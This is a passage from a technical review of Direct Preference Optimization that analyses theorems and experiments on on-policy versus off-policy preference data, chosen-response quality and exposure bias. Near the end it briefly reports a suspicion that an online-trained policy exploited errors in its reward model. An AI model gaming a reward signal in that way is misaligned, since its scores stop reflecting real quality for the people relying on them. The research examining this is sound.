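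The argument holds as long as nothing else lowers the bad response's probability, but other updates often do. In the three-word example, training on only the middling and rare words lowered the common word's probability from 0.70 to 0.50. Training on one response can also affect others that share its features. A model can therefore still learn to avoid a bad response that is missing from its training data, though this is harder.

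Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) state the point more strongly in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They show that a policy can minimise the DPO loss by being right about the responses in the data, whatever it does on other responses. Pan and colleagues have a related theorem. Kim, Bai and colleagues also claim that one training step changes a response's probability in proportion to the gap between its true chance of winning and the chance the model predicts, and leaves responses missing from the data unchanged. The three-word example shows that this can't be exactly right for a model whose probabilities add up to one. In their own test on a language model, a response similar to the chosen one also became more likely. When they trained on many pairs at once, many chosen responses became less likely.

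They also study better samples, using a toy problem in which responses are numbers and the best of $K$ samples replaces one of the two random ones. When the policy's average answer is three standard deviations from the right one and $K$ is large, the upper limit on the gradient is about five times as high as with ordinary sampling. The benefit is smaller near the right answer, where the loss also curves less, which can slow the final approach.

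They then ran DPO on Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT with UltraFeedback. Replacing the chosen responses with the best of the model's own samples produced a policy that beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons. Another round of replacement raised this to 58.6%. The new responses were both on-policy and selected for quality, so the experiment can't show which property helped.

Shi and colleagues' analysis of training speed is less favourable to on-policy sampling. It treats sampling from the reference model and sampling from the current policy as the same uniform sampler, for which the error after $T$ updates is at most $0.588^T$. For a mixed sampler, which adds pairs that contrast the current policy with the reference model, the error is at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$. After five updates, these bounds are 0.07 and 0.0000002. But the analysis assumes exact gradients and a sampler that reaches every response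 equally often, so poor coverage can't occur.

Their experiments used the same reward model to label the pairs and to judge the results. After three rounds on safety prompts, the win rates against the reference model were 73.3% for ordinary DPO, 78.3% for on-policy DPO and 80.7% for the mixed sampler. On general prompts they were 79.0%, 83.5% and 84.4%. Most of the gain came from switching to on-policy sampling, although their convergence rates predict no benefit from that switch. The inequality above explains the gain better, because on-policy pairs concentrate on responses that the policy is likely to write.

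### How well the assumptions fit language models

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the worse response sometimes wins, and how often it wins depends on the difference in reward, so that difference can be inferred from the win rate. In practice, the winner is often just the response that a reward model scores higher. The same response then wins every time, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards grows without limit. DPO therefore no longer moves towards the ideal policy in the theorems.

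The linear form of the policy is a larger simplification. It requires the features to stay fixed, whereas training a real network changes them. It also requires some value of $\theta$ to give exactly the ideal policy. If none does, an error remains however many rounds the training has. When Kim, Yun and colleagues extend their theory to more general policies, they must assume that coverage improves in a regular way as the policy approaches the target, because a small average error no longer guarantees this improvement.

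Every round also needs a reliable labeller, or the policy converges to the labeller's mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the policy labelled its own new responses using its implicit reward with a length penalty. The length-controlled win rate of a Llama-3 model rose from 18.2% to 25.1% in the first round and 27.6% in the second, then fell to 20.6% in the third. A Zephyr model also declined in the third round despite the fresh samples, going from 12.7% to 19.0%, 20.7% and then 14.0%.

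Labels may not be the only cause, since Chen and colleagues also reused the same prompts and replaced the reference model with the previous policy in each round. Kim, Yun and colleagues show that with this kind of replacement, if every round fits the same reward perfectly, $K$ rounds have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $K$, and the policy eventually writes only the highest-scoring response. In their tests, a method with this flaw peaked at 43.8% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five. The theorem for on-policy DPO keeps the original reference model fixed, which avoids the problem, but many practical versions replace it.

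The theorem requires far larger batches than the simple formula suggests. With ten features, $C = 1{,}000$ and only the constants the paper states, the guarantee starts at roughly 280 million pairs per round. Much of that number probably comes from loose bounds in the proof, so smaller batches may well work. But the comparison between 2,300 and 100,000 pairs only shows how the required number of pairs grows, and can't predict how many an actual training run would need.

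The theorems also don't give the coverage constant of a large model, which would determine how much it gains from fresh samples. In Tang and colleagues' replay experiment, small policies learned less from the same responses in shuffled order, which suggests that coverage is only part of the explanation.

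## What is the argument that exposure bias is not essential?

The theorems on coverage compare a model's fresh samples with its older ones. Pan and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) instead compare two ways a developer could spend effort, collecting on-policy data or improving the chosen responses. They conclude that the quality of the chosen response dominates, and that exposure bias "might not always be essential".

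The claim is cautious, and much of the case for it is indirect. The paper's theorems, like most of the coverage theorems, don't model prefixes, so they concern the kind of pairs DPO needs rather than exposure bias itself. Only one experiment mixes on-policy responses into the data, and they raised the win rate by almost five points.

### Good responses that are missing from the data

Theorem 4.1 is about a good response $y_h$ that appears in none of the pairs for its prompt. It states that a step of DPO leaves the probability of that response exactly where it was:

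$$\pi_{\theta_{t+1}}(y_h \mid x) = \pi_{\theta_t}(y_h \mid x)$$

Pan and colleagues infer that DPO can't promote good behaviour that is missing from the data, however low the loss gets. Their proof assumes that training can change $\log \rho(y)$ for one response without changing it for the others.

As the three-word example showed, that can't be exactly right. Suppose each response has its own logit, and a small step raises the logit of the chosen response by $\delta$ and lowers that of the rejected one by $\delta$. The log-probability of every absent response then changes by about

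$$-\delta\,\big(\pi(y_w \mid x) - \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

An absent response therefore becomes more likely whenever the rejected response is more likely than the chosen one, as is usually the case when the rejected response is on-policy and the chosen one is unfamiliar. For example, if the absent response starts at 0.25, the chosen one at 0.05 and the rejected one at 0.70, raising the chosen response's logit by one and lowering the rejected one's by one raises the absent response to 0.39. Part of the theorem still holds. All absent responses rise or fall by the same factor, so DPO in this simple model can't favour good ones over bad ones.

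With shared parameters, even that part fails. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) approximates the network near the start of DPO with the kind of feature model that Kim, Yun and colleagues use. In this model, a weight vector $v$ multiplies the features $\phi(x,y)$ of each response. DPO moves $v$ in the direction $\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$, which favours every response that shares the distinctive features of the chosen one. For example, suppose a programming task asks for the largest number in a list. If the chosen program picks the maximum and the rejected one picks the minimum, the update also favours other programs that pick the maximum, including ones that are not in the data.

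The experiments by Pan and colleagues are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Theorem 4.1. AlpacaEval 2 has its own prompts, so nearly every answer a model gives there is absent from the training data. Yet DPO on UltraFeedback raised the win rate from 12.7% to 36.5%, which could not have happened if such answers never changed. The theorem is best read as a warning that DPO gets no direct signal about responses missing from the training data.

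Proposition 4.2 covers responses that do appear in the data. It matches Kim, Bai and colleagues' claim that a response gains probability when the policy underestimates its chance of winning. The proof makes the same simplification. Razin and colleagues' single-token experiments contradict the result, because a chosen token that always won sometimes lost nearly all its probability.

### The policy that minimises the loss

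Theorem 4.3 is the centre of the argument. Write $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ for the distribution of chosen responses in the data and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ for that of rejected ones. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws from these distributions, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

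This has the same form as the ideal policy of RLHF, with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the reward. What DPO rewards, then, is appearing more often among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. The formula doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. According to Proposition 4.4, the same policy also minimises

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_w) - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_l) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

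so DPO pulls the policy towards the chosen responses, away from the rejected ones, and back towards the reference model.

Pan and colleagues interpret the formula to mean that DPO is "fundamentally limited by the quality of the chosen responses", but a worked example suggests otherwise. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with qualities 0, 1 and 2, and the rejected responses come from the reference model.

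| | Poor (0) | Fair (1) | Good (2) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model and rejected responses | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Chosen responses | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Trained policy, β = 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Trained policy, β = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 1.48 |
| Trained policy, β = 0.1 | under 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 2.00 |

With $\beta$ at 1, the policy reproduces the chosen distribution, which is the case Pan and colleagues mention. At lower values, it favours good responses more than the chosen distribution does. Their experiments use 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power, and the formula then gives the good response almost all the probability even though only 40% of the chosen responses were good. So the average quality of the chosen responses doesn't cap the policy's quality. They do limit the policy in another way, because a response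 that is sometimes rejected and never chosen ends up with no probability.

The chosen responses don't even need to be as good as the reference model's own. Suppose the chosen distribution is (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), with an average quality of 0.55, and the rejected distribution is (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), with an average quality of 0.25. At $\beta = 1$, the average quality of the reference model from the table improves from 0.70 to 1.15. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) makes this argument from experiments, reporting that preference tuning can succeed even with weak chosen responses.

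The formula also gives the rejected distribution as much influence as the chosen one. If the chosen responses stay as in the table, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the rejected distribution changes to (0.20, 0.30, 0.50), the policy becomes (0.72, 0.19, 0.08). Its average quality is 0.36, which is worse than before training. Pan and colleagues argue that the rejected responses often matter less because two rejected distributions can differ a lot where chosen responses are rare and still lead to similar policies. This holds as long as those responses stay much rarer among the chosen than among the rejected. If a response makes up 1% of the chosen responses and its share of the rejected ones drops from 30% to 0.1%, the chosen-to-rejected ratio rises from 0.03 to 10, and DPO starts to promote it.

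Another problem with assuming independence is that a labeller normally sees two responses and picks the better one, so which response is rejected depends on which is chosen. Suppose three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2 are equally common in the data, and labels follow Bradley-Terry. The true difference between adjacent rewards is 1, but $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ gives 0.87. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy would prefer the better of two adjacent responses by a factor of 5,800 instead of 22,000.

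Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, find that DPO on labelled pairs generally has no closed-form optimum, but that when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the optimum need not depend on how the responses were sampled. In that ideal case, with every response covered, the quality of the chosen responses would not affect the optimum, only how much data DPO needs to reach it.

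Real datasets are far from either ideal. Most have one pair per prompt, so the ratio is infinite for the chosen response and zero for the rejected one, and the final policy depends on the learning rate and when training stops. The theorem is a decent guide to the direction of training, but it can't show that the quality of the chosen responses matters most.

### On-policy rejected responses as fine-tuning

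Theorem 4.5, the result most closely related to on-policy data, covers the case where chosen responses come from a fixed source $\pi^*$, such as people or a stronger model, and the current policy generates a new rejected response at every step. Pan and colleagues show that, for small $\beta$, DPO is then almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

The derivation starts from the gradient of the DPO loss, in which each pair has the weight $\sigma(z)$ with $z = \hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)$. When $\beta$ is small, so is $z$, and the weight is close to a straight line:

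$$\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}z$$

The other ingredient is a standard identity for a policy's own samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

If the policy pushes down all its own samples equally, the pushes cancel on average, because the probabilities must still add up to one.

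Take the constant $\tfrac12$ first. The push against the rejected responses vanishes by the identity, which leaves $\beta/2$ times the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning. In the $\tfrac14 z$ part, the rejected responses contribute $\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}[\hat r(y_l)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)]$, which equals $\tfrac{\beta^2}{4}$ times the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model. What remains is a small correction to the strength of the fine-tuning term. Altogether,

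$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \;\approx\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

The straight line is a good approximation down to about $z = -1$, where it gives a weight of 0.25 against a true value of 0.27. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a pair reaches that point when the ratio between its two probabilities has grown by a factor of 22,000, or about 5% per word over 200 words. Beyond that the approximation gets worse, and the line is already negative when the true weight is 0.1.

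This result makes sense because the rejected responses give the model little information. Nobody has compared them with any other response. A new response counts as rejected because the policy wrote it, even if it is better than the fixed chosen response.

Combining Theorems 4.3 and 4.5 gives a consequence that Pan and colleagues don't draw. If the policy itself supplies the rejected responses, $\pi_l$ in the formula for the optimum has to equal the policy, and training settles where

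$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_w(y \mid x)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

For the three responses in the table and $\beta = 0.1$, this is (0.32, 0.30, 0.38), almost the same as the chosen distribution. With rejected responses frozen at the reference model, the good response reached a probability of 0.999. So the quality of the chosen responses roughly limits the quality of the trained model only when the rejected responses stay on-policy and unlabelled.

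Pan and colleagues tested the theorem by training on the best available chosen responses in both ways. The last row of the table is from another experiment, in which they paired the same chosen responses with the worst responses in the dataset. All rows except the first use UltraFeedback prompts.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Knowledge | Instructions | Truthfulness | Grade-school arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
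| Before training | 12.7% | 62.1% | 74.3% | 46.8% | 76.8% |
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses | 35.8% | 61.6% | 74.1% | 57.1% | 79.5% |
| DPO, on-policy rejected responses | 37.6% | 62.0% | 74.5% | 58.0% | 79.7% |
| DPO, worst off-policy responses rejected | 36.5% | 64.8% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 80.4% |

Online DPO and fine-tuning performed similarly, as predicted. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller collection of conversations, online DPO had a win rate of 19.0% and fine-tuning had 18.7%. Online DPO was slightly ahead in nine of the ten comparisons across the two datasets, so the rejected responses may have contributed a little.

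The last row fits less well with the view that rejected responses hardly matter. On UltraFeedback, DPO with bad off-policy responses beat both other methods on everything except AlpacaEval 2, by as much as four to five points on truthfulness. This result does support the doubts about on-policy data, since the policy's own unlabelled responses were mostly less useful here than bad off-policy ones.

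Cai and colleagues ran a similar comparison on programming problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on programs written by GPT-4o, then gave each model 24,248 new prompts with correct GPT-4o programs as chosen responses. Only the source of the rejected programs varied. The figures are the share of 5,000 test problems that each model solved, averaged over four attempts.

| Model | Fine-tuning on chosen | DPO, own rejects | DPO, gibberish rejects | DPO, best smaller model's rejects |
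|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 58.5% |
| 14B | 60.9% | 58.2% | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| 32B | 64.5% | 63.1% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| 72B | 65.0% | 65.1% | 65.2% | 67.5% |

Using DPO to make the model's own failures less likely worked worse than continued fine-tuning at three of the four sizes, and DPO's results were closest to fine-tuning's when the rejected text was gibberish. This doesn't refute Theorem 4.5, because the experiment doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The model's own rejects came from the checkpoint before DPO and were never refreshed, and Cai and colleagues kept only programs that failed a test. Some of the harm also seems to come from how the model samples. When it always took the most likely next token, training on its own rejects put the 72B model 1.5 points ahead of fine-tuning and the 7B model only one point behind.

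Still, with the chosen responses held constant, changing the source of the rejected ones changed the 7B model's score by almost six points. Part of the effect remained when Cai and colleagues paired each prompt with a wrong program written for a different prompt. The 14B model scored 62.0% with these mismatched rejects and 60.9% with gibberish. This is also good evidence against a literal reading of Theorem 4.1, because the model evidently learned something from features that programs share.

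### Labelled responses from the same policy

Pan and colleagues cite the methods of Guo and colleagues and of Dong and colleagues for the belief they are testing. In those methods, unlike in the setting of Theorem 4.5, the policy writes both responses and a labeller decides which is better. Pan and colleagues don't analyse this case. The derivation below is original to this report, but it uses only their two ingredients.

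Let $y$ and $y'$ be two samples from the current policy, and let $p(y \succ y')$ be the probability that the labeller prefers $y$. Define $W(\theta)$ as the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. Its value is one half at the moment of copying, but its gradient generally isn't zero, because some changes to the policy would make it win more often:

$$\nabla_\theta W = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \succ y')\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

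Either sample can turn out to be the chosen one, so averaging over both possibilities gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] = 2\,\nabla_\theta W$$

The rejected response has $1 - p$ in place of $p$. The 1 drops out by the identity for a policy's own samples, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big] = -2\,\nabla_\theta W$$

DPO pushes along the difference of the two, which is $4\nabla_\theta W$. The constant $\tfrac12$ in the weight therefore contributes $-2\beta\nabla_\theta W$ to the gradient of the loss. The $\tfrac14 z$ part doesn't depend on the labels, since swapping the two responses changes the sign of both its factors, and it comes to $\tfrac{\beta^2}{2}$ times the gradient of the KL divergence. The result is

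$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \;\approx\; -2\beta\,\nabla_\theta\Big(W(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{4}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

Each step is a policy gradient update, the basic update of reinforcement learning. It increases the policy's win rate against its current self minus a penalty for distance from the reference model, and it doesn't involve imitating a fixed set of responses.

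In the three-response example, fine-tuning towards (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) stops changing the policy once the policy matches that distribution. But if the qualities 0, 1 and 2 are Bradley-Terry rewards, the good response still beats a random sample from that policy 68% of the time, so training on labelled on-policy pairs keeps raising its probability.

The contrast also matters for exposure bias because labelled on-policy DPO, like MIXER, approximates reinforcement learning on whole responses, and so trains the model on the quality of text that continues its own prefixes. When the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones are on-policy, DPO approximates fine-tuning, which is teacher forcing. Theorem 4.5 therefore applies to a setting where leaving out the labels has removed most of the possible benefit of on-policy data, so it is not evidence against methods that include labels.

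In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved a result very close to this one for IPO, a relative of DPO with a fixed target for the gap. They showed that when the policy writes both responses, the expected IPO gradient exactly equals the gradient of a game in which the policy tries to beat itself, again with a KL penalty. Up to second order in $z$, the DPO loss is an IPO loss with a penalty of $\beta/4$, so the two derivations agree. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise interprets online IPO as a policy gradient that compares samples in groups of two.

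The equivalence is only approximate for DPO. Calandriello and colleagues show that online DPO and online IPO generally have different objectives, and *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives an example in which a lower DPO loss doesn't mean a higher win rate, even when sampling is fully online. The approximation should hold early in training, or as long as implicit rewards stay small.

### Chosen quality and the preference gap

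The experiments are better evidence than the theorems that chosen responses matter most. Pan and colleagues started every run from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2. Each prompt had five responses, some from the original datasets and some from Mistral models. A reward model ranked these responses from Best to Worst. The results are averages over three runs.

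One series of runs kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected response. The other kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen response. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best / Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best / Low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best / Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
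| Best / High | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High / Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium / Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low / Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

Changing the chosen response moved the UltraFeedback win rate by 10.7 points, and changing the rejected one moved it by 2.9, even though the rejected responses covered a wider range of quality. Per point of reward, the chosen response had about five times the effect of the rejected one.

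The paper describes the effect of rejected-response quality as having no consistent direction, which is true of Open Assistant 2. On UltraFeedback, however, worse rejected responses gave slightly better results at every step on AlpacaEval 2, the knowledge test and the instruction-following test, and this effect looks real.

Improving the chosen response while keeping the rejected one also widens the preference gap, so Pan and colleagues built more UltraFeedback datasets to separate the effect of chosen-response quality from that of the gap. The gap is nearly constant in the first comparison below, and the chosen responses are identical in the second.

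| What changed | Average reward of chosen | Gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen quality, large gap | −5.15 → −2.98 | 3.45 → 3.54 | 24.3% → 33.0% |
| Chosen quality, small gap | −6.59 → −3.56 | 1.49 → 1.34 | 21.3% → 28.4% |
| Gap, better chosen responses | −2.98 | 1.92 → 3.54 | 31.6% → 33.0% |
| Gap, slightly worse chosen responses | −3.56 | 1.34 → 4.51 | 28.4% → 29.2% |

Improving the chosen responses added 8.7 and 7.1 points, while only widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses added 1.4 and 0.8. The paper also reports gains of 4.6 and 3.0 points from a wider gap "with chosen quality held constant", but the chosen responses in that comparison differ by 0.6 and 1.4 points of reward, so the estimated gains of 1.4 and 0.8 points are more reliable.

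This is good evidence that, for this model and within this range, improving the chosen responses helps more than making the rejected ones worse. Pan and colleagues explain the common advice to seek large gaps between the two in the same way, since sampling more candidates and keeping the best one both widens the gap and improves the chosen response. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that DPO on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality did about as well as DPO on all 16,500. That makes the gap look more important, although those pairs may also have had better chosen responses.

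"Quality" throughout means the score from one reward model. Pan and colleagues defend this choice with a check on UltraFeedback prompts where the reward model and a language-model judge ranked responses differently. Training on the reward model's selection gave better results.

### What happened when they added on-policy data

To test exposure bias itself, Pan and colleagues took two UltraFeedback datasets, one with good chosen responses and one with poor ones, and replaced 10% or 20% of the pairs with pairs that included a response from the model.

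| Chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | Grade-school arithmetic | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (−0.93) | 0% | 34.5% | 80.8% | 58.6% |
| Good | 10% | 39.4% | 82.2% | 56.7% |
| Good | 20% | 39.2% | 81.9% | 56.4% |
| Poor (−4.18) | 0% | 25.8% | 79.3% | 56.1% |
| Poor | 10% | 27.7% | 80.0% | 56.2% |
| Poor | 20% | 27.4% | 79.6% | 56.2% |

Scores for knowledge and instruction-following changed by less than a point. Pan and colleagues conclude that reducing exposure bias can increase the benefit of good chosen responses but can't make up for bad ones.

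With good chosen responses, the on-policy data clearly helped. Changing one pair in ten raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 4.9 points to 39.4%, the highest in the paper. That gain is more than three times the largest effect of the gap alone. Arithmetic also improved, whereas Yan and colleagues found that off-policy chosen responses with on-policy rejected ones sometimes lowered maths scores. Truthfulness, however, fell by about two points.

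Unless the chosen responses changed too, the obvious explanation for the gain is the origin of the new rejected responses. Their quality can't explain it. They were the best of eight samples, so they were probably better than the "Low" responses they replaced, and better rejected responses slightly lowered the win rate in the earlier series.

The chosen responses may well have changed. The text describes the new responses as rejected, and an appendix says that datasets with the same chosen quality share the same chosen responses. But the pseudocode in the appendix gives a different procedure. For each selected prompt, the starting model writes eight responses and the reward model picks the best. If this response scores lower than the original chosen response, it becomes the rejected one. If it scores higher, it becomes the chosen one and the original chosen response becomes the rejected one.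 The original rejected response is dropped in both cases.

Under this procedure, adding on-policy data can only raise the quality of the chosen responses, so the experiment would partly measure the effect of that quality, which it is meant to hold constant. The published statistics don't show which version Pan and colleagues ran. For the dataset with good chosen responses and 10% on-policy data, the scores of the rejected responses match those of the original "Low" responses almost exactly, so the statistics probably describe the data before mixing.

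The comparison with poor chosen responses gives their average reward as −4.18, but all five scores in its 0% row are identical to those of the Low/Worst dataset, whose chosen responses average −4.90. The −4.18 average belongs to Medium/Worst, which scored 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2, 78.6% on arithmetic and 58.0% on truthfulness. The discrepancy is in the third version of Pan and colleagues' paper, last revised in November 2025.

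If the on-policy responses went into Medium/Worst, the right baseline changes the picture:

| Effect of 10% on-policy data | AlpacaEval 2 | Grade-school arithmetic | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good chosen responses | +4.9 | +1.4 | −1.9 |
| Poor, measured against Low/Worst | +1.9 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Poor, measured against Medium/Worst | +1.0 | +1.4 | −1.8 |

The interaction between on-policy data and the quality of the chosen responses then becomes stronger on AlpacaEval 2 but disappears on the other two benchmarks, where on-policy data would have had the same effect at both levels of quality. The claim that the benefit "strictly depends" on data quality would hold on only one benchmark. It also rests on only two levels of quality, and the two datasets differ in their rejected responses too.

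The experiment is also a limited test of what people usually mean by on-policy training. The starting checkpoint wrote all the new responses, and nobody refreshed them as the policy changed, so the result does not apply to training that updates the responses at every step or every round, as Guo and colleagues and Dong and colleagues did. Pan and colleagues used no more than 20% on-policy pairs in any run, because such shares are common in earlier work and larger ones can make training unstable. Their data can show that a small share helps a lot, but not how a mostly on-policy dataset would compare.

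They also didn't measure exposure bias. A higher win rate doesn't show that the model makes fewer errors when it continues its own text, since better coverage or more relevant rejected responses could produce the same gain. If training on its own prefixes were the main reason for the gain, we might expect a 20% share to help more than a 10% share, but it didn't.

On-policy data is not essential, in the sense that a model can learn a great deal without it. Purely off-policy pairs raised the win rate from 12.7% to 36.5%, and at every on-policy share in the experiment, good chosen responses added more (8.7 to 11.8 points) than on-policy data did (1.6 to 4.9 points). But Pan and colleagues found the largest gain from on-policy data when the chosen responses were already good, so it still matters for a developer who has such responses.

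## Is it the origin of the responses or their quality that matters?

When a developer replaces other models' responses with the policy's own, the quality and style of the responses change too, because a larger model usually gives better answers and every model has its own habits of length, layout and wording. The number of models writing the responses often changes as well. *DCRM* (2025), a paper on measuring the quality of preference pairs, sorts common datasets by which models write the responses and how the responses are labelled. Sometimes one model writes both responses and a reward model ranks them. In datasets like UltraFeedback, several models write the responses and a judge ranks them. Some developers use no judge and prefer the response from the model they believe is stronger.

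Comparisons of on-policy with off-policy data often also compare pairs sampled from one model with pairs whose responses come from two different models. Two samples from the same model share a style, so the preference label has to reflect some other difference. Responses from different models may differ in style throughout, and the policy can learn that style instead of what made the preferred response better.

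### Swapping the authors

A fair test needs two models, A and B. Each writes many responses to the same prompts, and one reward model scores them all. The experimenter then keeps pairs from A and pairs from B that match in chosen quality, preference gap and length, and trains both models on both datasets. If $G(m,d)$ is the gain of model $m$ from data written by model $d$, the benefit of learning from one's own responses is

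$$\tfrac12\big[G(A,A) - G(A,B) + G(B,B) - G(B,A)\big]$$

Training both models matters because the matching will never be perfect. Suppose A's data improve any model by two points and B's by one, so origin makes no difference. Training only A would wrongly suggest a benefit from on-policy data, because A gains one point more from its own responses than from B's. B gains one point less from its own responses than from A's, so the two differences cancel and the formula correctly gives zero.

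Neither Tang and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues ran such a swap. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) ran part of it in *CROCO*. Two multilingual models, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B, each wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts in each of seven languages, and a reward model scored them. For each prompt, the chosen response had the highest score, and the rejected response had the score closest to two standard deviations below the average. They ran DPO on each language separately and on all seven together, for 14 settings per model, and tested the results on EuroEval, a collection of tests of reading, knowledge and language use.

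After training on its own responses, EuroLLM-9B beat its starting version in 10 of the 14 settings. Zhang and colleagues report 11 of 14 for aya-3B, but their tables show only 7, with no gain above 0.6 points. They then trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs of responses that aya-3B had written. These are the changes in EuroLLM-9B's average score.

| Test language | Own pairs, one language | aya-3B's pairs, one language | Own pairs, all languages | aya-3B's pairs, all languages |
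|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.0 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| Dutch | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| English | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| French | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| German | +1.0 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Italian | +3.6 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Spanish | −1.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.3 |

EuroLLM-9B did better with its own responses than with aya-3B's in 10 of the 14 comparisons, and its average gain was 0.55 points with its own and 0.14 with aya-3B's. Two odd results in the single-language runs affect these averages. Training on its own responses raised one Italian knowledge score from 52.6 to 62.0 and lowered a Spanish one from 63.4 to 53.1. Without those two settings, the average gains are 0.45 and 0.19, so the advantage of using its own responses is about a quarter of a point.

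Zhang and colleagues conclude that origin, "not data quality", causes the gap, but they did not match the quality of the two datasets. aya-3B's responses had lower average reward-model scores in every language. They were also sampled at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM-9B. At 0.1, a model nearly always picks its most likely next word, so aya-3B's 64 responses to a prompt were probably very similar. The best of them may have been hardly better than the rejected one. Razin and colleagues found that pairs of near-identical responses are the most likely to make the chosen response less probable.

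aya-3B's responses did little for aya-3B either. Its average gain from its own data was 0.06 points, less than EuroLLM-9B gained from the same data. This points to a problem with the data, though aya-3B may also just be harder to improve on these tests. The missing result is aya-3B trained on EuroLLM-9B's responses. Zhang and colleagues write that the effect appears whichever model supplies the off-policy data, but they publish figures for only one direction. With the averages above, the formula gives a benefit from origin only if aya-3B would gain less than about half a point from EuroLLM-9B's responses. That could easily be true, since aya-3B barely moved with its own.

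EuroEval may also be the wrong benchmark for detecting the swap's effect. On open-ended prompts, one judge model preferred the trained aya-3B to its starting version in all seven languages, with win rates of 55.5% to 66.3%, though a second judge put the win rate slightly below 50% in Danish and English. So aya-3B did learn something from its data, and the swap might have had a different result on open-ended prompts, but Zhang and colleagues don't report results for it there.

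Zhang and colleagues also compared offline with online DPO, training EuroLLM-9B in Danish with 16 responses per prompt for the online run. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. They suspect that the online policy learned to exploit errors in the reward model. They also cite Pan and colleagues' theorem that online DPO reduces to fine-tuning, but the theorem doesn't cover labelled pairs in which the policy wrote both responses. Both runs used the policy's own responses, so the comparison tests the freshness of responses rather than their origin. The result conflicts with the large online gains that Lanchantin and colleagues found, and Zhang and colleagues call it only suggestive. Danish was also the one language in which EuroLLM-9B gained more from aya-3B's responses than from its own in both regimes.

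### Learning from two weaker models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn a lot from the responses of two weaker models, so it needs neither its own responses nor excellent chosen ones. Their hypothesis is that a chosen response no better than the model's own can still improve the model, as long as the rejected response is worse in some informative way.

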